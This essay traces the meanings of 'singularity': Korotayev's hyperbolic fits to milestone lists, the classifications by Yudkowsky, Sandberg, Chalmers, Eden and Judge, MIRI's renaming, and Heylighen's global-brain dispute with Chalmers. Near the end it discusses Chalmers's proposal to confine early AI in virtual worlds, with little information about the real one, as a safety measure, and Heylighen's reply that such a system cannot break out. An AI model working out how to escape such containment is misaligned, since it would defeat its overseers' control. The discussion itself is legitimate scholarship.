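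Andrey Korotayev derived equations from charts of this kind. He is a Russian scholar of "big history", which treats the cosmos, life and human society as a single history. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) analyses two lists. Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva, compiled the first, which Kurzweil used. It contains 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow who knew nothing of Modis's work, compiled the second, which contains 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life.

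Following a technique of Panov's, Korotayev converted each waiting time into a rate. If the next milestone arrived after a hundred years, the rate was one hundredth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the curve, and the date at which it diverges, that fitted the rates best:

Modis's list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Both exponents are practically 1, so both curves are simple hyperbolas. With a numerator of 2, the wait for the next milestone is always half the time remaining before the singularity. Milestones should therefore arrive about once a century in 1829, two hundred years before the singularity, and about once a millennium in the year 29. The fit looks very close, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of about 0.999 for each list. Korotayev adds that von Foerster's population formula has nearly the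 same exponent as Panov's list and, to the nearest year, the same singularity date.

Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential. A few pages after the milestone chart, Kurzweil prints the curve y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but does not notice that his own milestones follow it. Korotayev is right about the shape, but Kurzweil did not want a date from that chart. When Kelly's essay cited Kevin Drum's extension of the chart's straight line, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said that the only point of such graphs was to show that acceleration had taken place.

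Korotayev takes the date of the singularity seriously, but he argues that there is no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around it. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution will slow in the long term. He uses population growth as a precedent. P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* reprints a passage in which he says there are no grounds to expect population growth to leap by 13 November 2026.

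He was right about population. Technology is much less certain to follow the same course, because population growth slowed for a specific reason, smaller families, and invention has no obvious equivalent. The mathematical results that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 hardly suggest that discovery is slowing, although one year cannot settle a claim about the long term. Modis also expects a levelling off, and argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that exponentials do not exist in nature and that every apparent one is the early part of an S-curve.

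Korotayev and Kurzweil use the word "singularity", and nearly the same dates, for opposite forecasts. Kurzweil expects the fastest change in history to come in the decades after 2029, while Korotayev's forecast implies that it will have come in the years before. Either outcome would be a general singularity, because the old trend would no longer predict later change, but only Kurzweil's forecast requires greater-than-human intelligence.

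### Do the lists create the curve?

The milestone argument depends on which events count. An author with no theory of acceleration, who simply knows more about recent times than remote ones, might choose one event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000, one from 1,000 and so on. The gap after each event would then be half the event's age, so the rate of events would be 2 divided by the age. This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with the same numerator and exponent. It diverges in the year the author is writing, so a medieval author who chose events the same way would have found a singularity in the Middle Ages.

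The fitted dates of 2027 and 2029 fall a little after the lists were made, so they seem to escape this objection. Because Modis counts his years back from 2000, it is easy to check how firmly the data exclude an earlier date. The table compares the last five waits on his list with two hyperbolas, each with a numerator of 2. One diverges in 2000, as the monk's habit would produce, and the other in 2029.

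| Milestone, with years before 2000 | Actual wait | Curve ending in 2000 | Curve ending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome (1,440) | 901 | 720 | 735 |
| Renaissance, printing press (539) | 314 | 270 | 284 |
| Industrial revolution (225) | 125 | 113 | 127 |
| Modern physics, cars, radio (100) | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| DNA structure, transistor (50) | 45 | 25 | 40 |

In the first four rows the two curves do about equally well. A difference of 29 years is invisible for milestones thousands or millions of years old. Only the last wait, from 1950 to 1995, clearly favours 2029. Modis's list has nothing between those years, but Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer. Adding it would cut the wait to about 25 years and pull the date earlier, so the date of the singularity depends heavily on whether the personal computer counts as a milestone.

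The R² of 0.999 is less reassuring than it might seem, because the rates on these lists range over about eight powers of ten, and any curve that rises by the right amount overall will account for nearly all of that variation. Individual waits can still easily be wrong by a fifth.

Compilers also decide how much to put into a single milestone, and the lists contain no rule for this. One of Modis's entries combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Another combines the invention of the zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. Recent change would have looked faster if the modern entry had been split, and slower if it had been merged with the one before.

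Kurzweil says that the straight line does not depend on his choice of events, and he plots fifteen lists from different sources that all show the same trend. Two of the lists are by Modis, so the support is slightly weaker than fifteen independent lists would provide. Combining lists averages out the quirks of individual authors, but it cannot remove a bias they share, and they may share one because they all look back from roughly the same present.

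Korotayev has better evidence that the two lists are independent. Modis and Panov had no source in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian research. Their lists share only one milestone with roughly the same name and date, the origin of life. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them "really weak". He is impressed that such different lists yield the same curve. Yet if the curve were a feature of history itself, one would expect two careful observers to agree about the events at least as well as about their spacing. Modis and Panov agree on the spacing but not on the events, which is what a shared way of choosing milestones would produce.

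Despite this problem, there is still evidence of acceleration. Life on Earth consisted of single cells for well over a billion years, while the last two centuries have brought railways, antibiotics and computers, however one groups them. Population figures are also less affected by the problem, since nobody chooses which people to count, although the early figures are rough estimates. The dates, however, cannot be treated as precise. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, a set of slides by Korotayev (2017), also gives a date of 2004 for a "Panov–Diakonov singularity". *End of the world in 2026?* refits von Foerster's model and finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also gives a reasonable fit. Because the dates range from 2004 to 2100, the near agreement of 2026, 2027 and 2029 looks like weaker evidence for a law of history.

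### Growth in steps, and a singularity already past

Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to Vinge's opaque wall, found a different pattern in similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) he used estimates of total world output over two million years. Instead of a single hyperbola he fitted a series of exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. While people lived by hunting, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming reduced this to 909 years, and industry to 6.3. (That last figure is faster than the world economy has actually grown. In Hanson's model industry was still displacing farming and had not yet reached full speed.)

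Such a staircase of exponentials looks much like a hyperbola from a distance, because each step is steeper than the one before. But it never reaches infinity and implies no date for a singularity. It suggests only that another step may come. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century, and his caution is justified, since he was predicting a third jump from two. The data also share a weakness with the milestones, because the output figures for most of those two million years are guesses based on population figures that are themselves guesses. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson named machines able to do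 human work as the likeliest cause of the next jump, which would make the technological singularity one of a series of general singularities.

If a hundredfold jump in the growth rate is enough for a singularity, at least one has happened within recorded history. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches the same conclusion without Hanson's figures in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post he describes as a "semi-crank pet notion". He argues that the Singularity was the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, the period meets the usual criteria. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee, and the change disoriented people and remade their societies. Old constraints of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing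 information and controlling behaviour also arose, which Shalizi identifies as markets and modern bureaucracies.

The first items on Shalizi's list describe a general singularity, and the case for them is strong. A forecaster in 1750 who extended the trends of the previous thousand years would have missed nearly everything about 1918. The markets and bureaucracies come closer to the global brain, since they consist of people and the links between them, and no single member directs the whole. But Shalizi denies that they are intelligent in the way people are, so they do not meet Vinge's condition unless one counts coordination as thought. Vinge would have to say that the nineteenth century was a very large but ordinary technological revolution. Kurzweil could not say this under his first definition, because the industrial revolution transformed human life rapidly, deeply and irreversibly,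 which fits that definition except for the word "future".

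## How Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Chalmers sorted the meanings

Whether the industrial revolution was a singularity depends partly on how the word is defined. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who commented on Vinge's essay, noticed this problem as early as September 1997, when he discussed the definition of the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless in a mailing-list reply. On that definition, he wrote, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction, even if everything else looked like a singularity.

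The next year, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom divided the idea into three claims: Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. He therefore could not say whether, if only Unpredictability proved false, there would be no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

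### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) is the best-known classification of the term's meanings. He wrote it for the blog of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each school, he gives a core claim and a strong claim that goes further.

The *accelerating change* school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because new technology speeds up further change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as artificial intelligence will arrive.

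Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to the *event horizon* school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on them through AI or links between brains and computers, and that the future will then differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future will be absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves one could predict only by playing at its level.

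Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. For instance, people with computers linked to their brains would probably use their new abilities to design better links. The strong claim is that this loop grows like a runaway nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

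The chain reaction depends on k, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers, which Yudkowsky puts at more than 1.000. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k), or 10. If k is 0.99, the total is 100. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the hundredth round brings nearly 14,000 improvements. The core claim is true for any k above zero, since the feedback is real even when it dies out. Only the strong claim needs k to be above 1, so evidence that AI helps people build better AI supports the core claim without establishing the strong one.

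Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who predicts 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The prediction also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should speed up once the researchers think at the speed of transistors. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not discuss this pair. Someone who says that an explosion will continue until it produces superintelligence is predicting a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

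The claims conflict only when someone applies them to the same years. A forecaster can use a smooth curve to date the arrival of AI and then stop using it. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his dates on hardware trends and said the period afterwards could not be foreseen.

Yudkowsky complains that people mash the three schools into "Singularity paste". He is even more annoyed by a "fourth meaning", which he calls *apocalyptism*, the vague belief that some crazy nerds expect a huge, unspecified nerd event. He also rejects definitions offered without an argument. His example is the FAQ of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for human enhancement, which defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky asks why that moment is interesting, apart from its definition.

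This test is fair, but Korotayev's later account passes it. His premises are the growth curves and the precedent of population, and his conclusion is that global evolution will slow down. Turchin's metasystem transition also includes a theory of how separate systems unite. Yudkowsky's classification has no school for either account. His placement of Vinge is also debatable. He says the event horizon is the original meaning of the word, but Vinge himself called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and treated unpredictability as its consequence.

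### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the meanings of "singularity" twice. In comments from 1998, the writer Damien Broderick reports an earlier list of Sandberg's with three meanings: a "Transcension" in which people become something more than human, an inflexion point, and a prediction horizon. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine.

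| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
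| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old ones | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings rewards and instability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
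| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any; possibly Frank Tipler |

Sandberg considers A, E and the combination of C with D to be the major groupings, which are close to Yudkowsky's schools. He also distinguishes local singularities, in which one system or small group takes off, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes. He further distinguishes fast singularities from slow ones, on any timescale from that of computers to that of history.

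The global brain belongs under F, Sandberg's phase transition. He lists Turchin and Heylighen there, along with Teilhard, a Jesuit thinker who expected human minds to unite in a planet-wide sphere of thought, the "noosphere". The category covers both the emergence of a new metasystem level and the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligences. These may look like similar breaks to a forecaster, but they are very different for the people involved, who become parts of the new system in the first case and disappear in the second.

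Sandberg also finds the metasystem transition rather vague as a model. Unless someone describes in detail how the smaller systems behave, he writes, "the transition is undefined". There are analogies in biology, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, but they provide no threshold for judging when human society has completed the same step.

He treats Heylighen's more quantitative version separately, under A, B and F together. Heylighen argues that competition for scarce resources favours technologies that do more with less. People also coordinate indirectly by leaving useful traces in a shared environment (biologists call this *stigmergy*), so a solution that one person finds spreads to others and makes the next solution easier to find. Sandberg reports that Heylighen compares this process to a population model of Korotayev's:

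dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is the population, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, the population grows towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, more people and better technology both speed up invention. If the population is always at its limit, then N = bT, and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = cN². Von Foerster's doomsday comes from the same squared term, which again gives a finite-time singularity.

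Population growth has fallen below such a curve since the 1970s. Heylighen replies that parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, so growth depends more on T and less on N. This may be right, but the theory then no longer predicts how many people there will be, so population figures cannot confirm it, and T is much harder to measure.

Sandberg classifies models by letter, which makes it easy to see which meanings can occur separately. In one of his examples, human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale while machine intelligence starts at 10 and gains 2 points every year, so machines overtake people after 45 years without any acceleration. This is a singularity of types D and F but not of type A. People might still experience it as sudden, since they notice differences in intelligence much more readily near the human level. In a study of the history of physics, D. J. LePoire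 fitted S-shaped curves to progress in its various branches, and the centre of the combined curve fell in 1925. That would put a type H singularity in the past, at least in physics, with no superintelligence involved.

Hardly anyone defends type I, but Sandberg thinks the word "singularity" has misled critics into dismissing the whole subject as physically impossible. He compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying. An equation that reaches infinity in 2050 might therefore describe growth well until 2040 and indicate that something else will take over.

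Sandberg found many models of economic growth but a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion. He thought filling this gap might be the most important problem in the field, and also the hardest, because it seems to require some understanding of superhuman minds in general. In *Models of a Singularity* (2011), he kept all nine meanings and repeated his warning that writers conflate events that would probably, but not necessarily, happen together.

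### Chalmers's three senses and two other lists

Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's list useful but arranges the meanings by strictness instead of by school. In the *loose* sense, a singularity is any process in which accelerating technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the *very strict* sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Between them is a sense he describes as "perhaps" the *core* one, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which each system designs a better one. This explosion need not involve faster computers or reach infinity. Chalmers uses the word only in this sense for the rest of his paper.

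Chalmers's core sense suits a philosopher who wants an argument with premises people can examine, since Good supplied one. But it defines the singularity by how superintelligence comes about. If human engineers built a superintelligent machine themselves, and it never designed a successor, that would meet Vinge's condition but not Chalmers's. The core sense also leaves out a global brain that becomes more capable only because its members are better organised.

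In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) tried to bring the meanings back together. Eden, of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, had helped edit a volume of essays by supporters and critics. He concluded that "all careful expositions" of a technological singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This conclusion depends on which expositions he considers careful. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier ones in cosmic evolution, and Eden treats this as an argument against the singularity rather than another version of it.

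Eden then divides the singularity again into two scenarios. In one, artificial minds become superintelligent, and in the other, humans who have merged with technology do. He blames much of the public confusion on mixing up the two, since writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as a triumph. A network of ordinary people and programs that is superintelligent only as a whole doesn't fit either scenario well.

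Such networks appear in several places in a list by Anthony Judge, a writer on international organisations and global problems. His website published it as Laetus in Praesens' *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009). Judge collects ten varieties of singularity, and three of them correspond to ideas that other authors often run together:

- The *technological singularity* comes when artificial intelligence so far exceeds the human brain that ordinary people can no longer keep up. Judge suggests that it might really be the moment when humanity becomes dependent on "a cognitive Zimmer Frame", or walking frame.
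- The *metasystem transition* produces a higher level of complexity and control. Judge cites Turchin and Heylighen.
- The *singularity of planetary consciousness* is a change in awareness. It includes Teilhard's noosphere, the ancient idea of a world soul, and the recognition that all life on Earth is interdependent.

It is useful to distinguish control from awareness because either could occur without the other. A worldwide system could coordinate billions of people, as financial markets already do, without anyone, or the system itself, feeling part of a greater whole. People might also come to feel deeply united without becoming any better organised.

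Judge also lists a mix of other varieties. A *cognitive singularity* occurs when there is more vital information than any group of people can process. In a *communication singularity*, minds enhanced by computers exchange thoughts instantly. *Globality* is the integration of trade, finance and communications, and Judge mentions the phrase "global brain" here. The *subjective* variety is a drastic change in human experience or the arrival of minds too opaque for people to understand, and the *spiritual* one is a rapid inner awakening. He also includes a *symmetry group* singularity, borrowed from mathematics, and a *metaphorical* one. The categories overlap. Judge says, for example, that the metasystem transition includes the transition associated with the technological singularity. The list is more useful as evidence of how widely the word had spread by 2009 than as a way to divide its meanings.

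### One scenario, different verdicts

Suppose that people and AI programs gradually become better connected over sixty years. By the end, their network solves scientific and political problems that no member could solve alone, and shared procedures that no one controls determine what most members work on. Technology advances steadily throughout. No program improves itself without human help, and people can always make sensible forecasts for the next decade.

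None of the authors discusses this case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Author | Is it a singularity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No, on any of the strong claims | Change does not accelerate, forecasts still work and there is no chain reaction |
| Sandberg | Yes, of type F | Society has a new level of organisation, and a singularity may be slow and global |
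| Chalmers | No, in any of the three senses | There is no ever faster change, recursive explosion or infinity |
| Eden | No | Acceleration and discontinuity are both missing |
| Judge | Yes, as a metasystem transition | A higher level of control has emerged |

Two of these answers are uncertain because they depend on whether the network itself counts as a mind. If it does, then technology has improved on human intelligence, which meets much of Yudkowsky's *core* claim for the event-horizon school. The network would also be an example of Sandberg's type D. Vinge's Internet scenario raised the same question.

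More of the verdicts change if the network uses its new abilities to redesign itself, and each redesign leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky could then call it an intelligence explosion, even though people are part of the system. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* deliberately uses "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Chalmers's core sense might also apply, if designing a better network counts as what Good meant by designing a better machine. Sandberg would label the change C as well as F.

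The authors disagree about whether a new form of organisation is enough for a singularity, or whether the system must also go on to make itself more intelligent. The presence of humans does not determine whether a system counts as a singularity on any of these lists.

### The flight from the word

Sorting the meanings did not stop people from confusing them, and some writers wanted to replace the word. Brad Templeton argued for this in a 2004 blog post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He thought the public missed the metaphor because they did not know what a singularity was in mathematics. Templeton himself made a mistake when explaining it, writing that 1/x increases "exponentially" as x approaches zero, when its growth is hyperbolic.

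The confusion caused practical problems for the Singularity Institute. An undated post from before its renaming, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary. The institute was concerned with the intelligence explosion, and the summary did not mention accelerating change. According to the post, the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book had led most people to associate the word with accelerating change. The post also mentions a friend in Britain who avoided the word when discussing the risks of AI, because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version "a bit mental".

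Explaining the distinctions between kinds of singularity did not necessarily help. One reader commented that outsiders could dismiss them as doctrinal squabbling among people obsessed with technology curves. The post lists the I. J. Good Institute as one possible new name, and readers suggested the AI Risk Reduction Center and, less seriously, the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction.

The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name on 30 January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to its announcement (MIRI, 2013), Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had helped to create, had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The two organisations agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. Market research also favoured a more general name, because researchers said they could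 feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute's mission remained to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, did the same on intellectual grounds. He writes that authors have used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument about an intelligence explosion, and especially about superintelligent machines. He also wanted to separate that argument from growth curves such as Kurzweil's. He thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously, even if past economic growth implied nothing about the future.

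Many researchers have followed him. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of advanced AI, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer uses it much. The community instead distinguishes an *intelligence explosion*, which is Good's loop of self-improvement, from a *takeoff*, which is the transition to superintelligence and can be hard (fast) or soft (slow). A hard takeoff could happen without self-improvement if human engineers made a large enough leap, and the researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff. The research organisation Forethought also chose "intelligence explosion" rather than "singularity" for the title of its paper about the challenges of very rapid technological progress,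 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

The new terms are clearer, but they cover less. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a process, so it is an awkward name for the moment of the break or the period that follows. It also corresponds to only one of Sandberg's nine meanings, so it would help a global brain theorist replace "singularity" only if the network improved itself explosively. Changing the vocabulary also does not remove the assumptions behind the old word. Fisher and Severini doubt that the writers who distanced themselves from the language of the Singularity have abandoned its view of history.

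Outside research, the word "singularity" is as popular as ever, and people are again mixing its meanings. In February 2025 Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman, who quotes him, takes the singularity to be a runaway intelligence explosion and the event horizon to be the point at which a system can improve itself without human help. In Yudkowsky's terms, Musk was using the name of the event horizon school for an event that belongs to the intelligence explosion school.

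## Heylighen's dispute with Chalmers over machine and network

Chalmers chose to use "singularity" only for an intelligence explosion. Two years later, in a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he counted about seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics. Because of his narrow definition, this group included Francis Heylighen, who expects a singularity and has suggested a date for it.

Heylighen and Chalmers disagree about what will become superintelligent. Chalmers's argument concerns a series of artificial systems, each designing the next. Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks such a series would soon stop improving. He expects superhuman intelligence to come from the whole network of people, computers and other technologies, which makes him a believer in the global brain singularity.

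### How a network could coordinate itself

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the idea back to Aristotle, who compared society to a living thing. In the nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer called society an organism whose parts depend on one another more as it grows. But he thought all its members shared in its consciousness, so he never identified anything like a brain. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. Teilhard thought consciousness increases with the number of connections in a system, so an increasingly connected humanity would come to think as one. He sometimes called the result a "brain of brains", according to Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*. Turchin contributed the concept of the metasystem transition in 1977 and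 predicted that people would eventually connect their nervous systems directly. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 and hoped meditation would help people work together more deeply.

Heylighen complains that writers like Russell never explain how the new level of organisation would arise. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress put the number of neurons in the brain at about ten billion and observed that the Earth would soon have about as many people. Heylighen replies that the usual estimate for neurons is now 100 billion, so the two numbers no longer match.

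Separate organisms have rarely evolved into larger ones, because free riders, who live off the work of others without contributing, tend to ruin the arrangement. For this reason, Heylighen does not think humanity is a superorganism yet. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that a shared culture could restrain free riders, because a lone free rider in a group whose members imitate one another comes under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules encourage cooperation then outcompete the rest. This can explain how cooperation spreads among rival groups, but it explains less about the final step to a single worldwide culture, which would have no rivals.

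Heylighen's account of the network starts with friction, the loss of matter, energy and information as they move through society. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) argues that competition favours whatever achieves more with less, so these losses gradually shrink. A cue that strikes a billiard ball passes on nearly all its energy, and a good shot along a row may set a dozen balls moving. A ball of soft clay struck equally hard barely moves, and the chain ends there. Information can be lost in a similar way. A story passed by word of mouth from a neighbour to his aunt, then to her friend and the friend's hairdresser, soon loses details and picks up errors. If each of them forwards an email instead, the story arrives intact.

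If each retelling preserves 80 per cent of the details, about 11 per cent are left after ten retellings. At 99 per cent, it takes more than 220 retellings to lose as much, about twenty times as many. Transmission speed has risen by an even larger factor. Heylighen estimates that a letter carried on horseback delivered about 0.03 bits per second, compared with billions through an optical fibre.

Longer chains also cause people who could once ignore one another to get in one another's way, and they can spread a local failure across the world. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen argues that reduced friction makes some processes unstable, so society needs a stronger "nervous system" to control them.

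Heylighen does not think anyone needs to be in charge of this nervous system. Coordination can come from stigmergy, a word the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined to explain how termites build their nests. *Stigmergy* (2026), by Heylighen, describes the mechanism. A termite drops a grain of soil where others have accumulated. The larger pile attracts more grains, and a complicated nest grows although no termite has a plan of it. An ant that finds food reinforces the scent trail it followed, and other ants prefer the stronger trails and strengthen them further. On Wikipedia, a reader corrects a mistake, and the new version prompts someone else to add what is still missing. In each case, traces of earlier work guide what is done next, so the contributors need not meet, agree on a plan or even be active at the same time. This is distributed cognition, thinking that several people and tools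 carry out jointly.

The web can also learn from traces people leave unintentionally. In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed algorithms to strengthen the links that many users followed, much as connections between brain cells grow stronger with use. If people often went from page A to page B and then C, the system would eventually create a direct link from A to C. Heylighen extrapolated his hyperbolic model of innovation to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the transition to a global brain.

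A small experiment in Brussels tested whether stigmergy works within an hour as well as over years. Heylighen reports in *Collective Thinking* (2026) that about thirty people, most of them anonymous, edited a shared document at the same time without a leader or assigned tasks. One session produced a story, *The Museum of Unfinished*, and another produced a discussion paper about stigmergy. The paper was easier because people could choose separate sections, whereas a story's events and characters have to fit together. Heylighen defines collective intelligence as a group's capacity to do better than its members could separately, but he reports no comparison with what one good writer could have done in an hour, so the experiment is better evidence that leaderless collaboration is possible than that it is especially intelligent.

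### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's version of Good's argument uses three labels for artificial systems, with a premise leading to each. It does not include a network.

1. There will be *AI*, which is at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be *AI+*, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be *AI++*, which is superintelligence.

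Chalmers assumes in each premise that no war, ban or other defeater intervenes. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers's main reason for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued in 2010 that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. After reading the commentaries, he gave this second argument a lesser role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that any beings who wondered about it would necessarily live on a planet where it had evolved.

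The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible because, as he remarks, better sex does not produce geniuses. Copying brains more accurately would not produce intelligence far beyond the human level either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it to work.

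Chalmers's third premise depends on the *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain stays below 22 per cent.

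Chalmers expects the gains to continue, since small differences in ability can greatly change what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. A defender of the network could answer that Turing relied heavily on other people's work. He used his theoretical computing machine of 1936 to settle a question that the mathematician David Hilbert had posed, and he built on the methods of the logician Kurt Gödel.

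According to Chalmers, the argument also works if intelligence is not a single quantity. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, that correlates with other capacities people care about. If the correlation is weak, machines might become very good at programming while remaining poor at other things, such as making peace.

### A brain in a vat

Chalmers (2010) recommended, as a safety measure, developing the first AI systems in virtual worlds and giving them as little information as possible about the real one. In his commentary *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) argued that intelligence could not develop in such isolation. The title refers to a similar situation in an old philosophical thought experiment, in which a brain floats in a tank while a computer supplies all its sensations.

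One of his reasons is embodied cognition, the view that intelligence depends on a body's continuous interaction with the world. A fielder catches a ball by watching it as she runs and using what she sees to adjust each step, rather than by first calculating where it will land. On this view, much of human intelligence consists of feedback loops like this, which carry a great deal of information through the senses and muscles. A program that only exchanges symbols with its programmer has hardly any of these loops.

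Heylighen also thinks that an isolated machine would lack the values it needs to decide which problems matter and which solutions are good enough. People can make these decisions because they have long experience in a complicated environment. A machine without such experience would have little to guide its choice of improvements. In his reply, Chalmers called this point "intriguing" because it would make values a resource that an intelligence explosion could run short of, as it could of energy.

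Chalmers nevertheless had a brief answer to both objections. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they can simulate the environment along with the brain. This also removes the problem of values, since Heylighen expected AI to be short of values only because it lacked a rich environment. Chalmers admits that his timeline is not science, but he gives engineers until the end of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections, another century for the remaining details of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. By this estimate, even if Heylighen is right about the body, the singularity would be delayed by only a hundred years.

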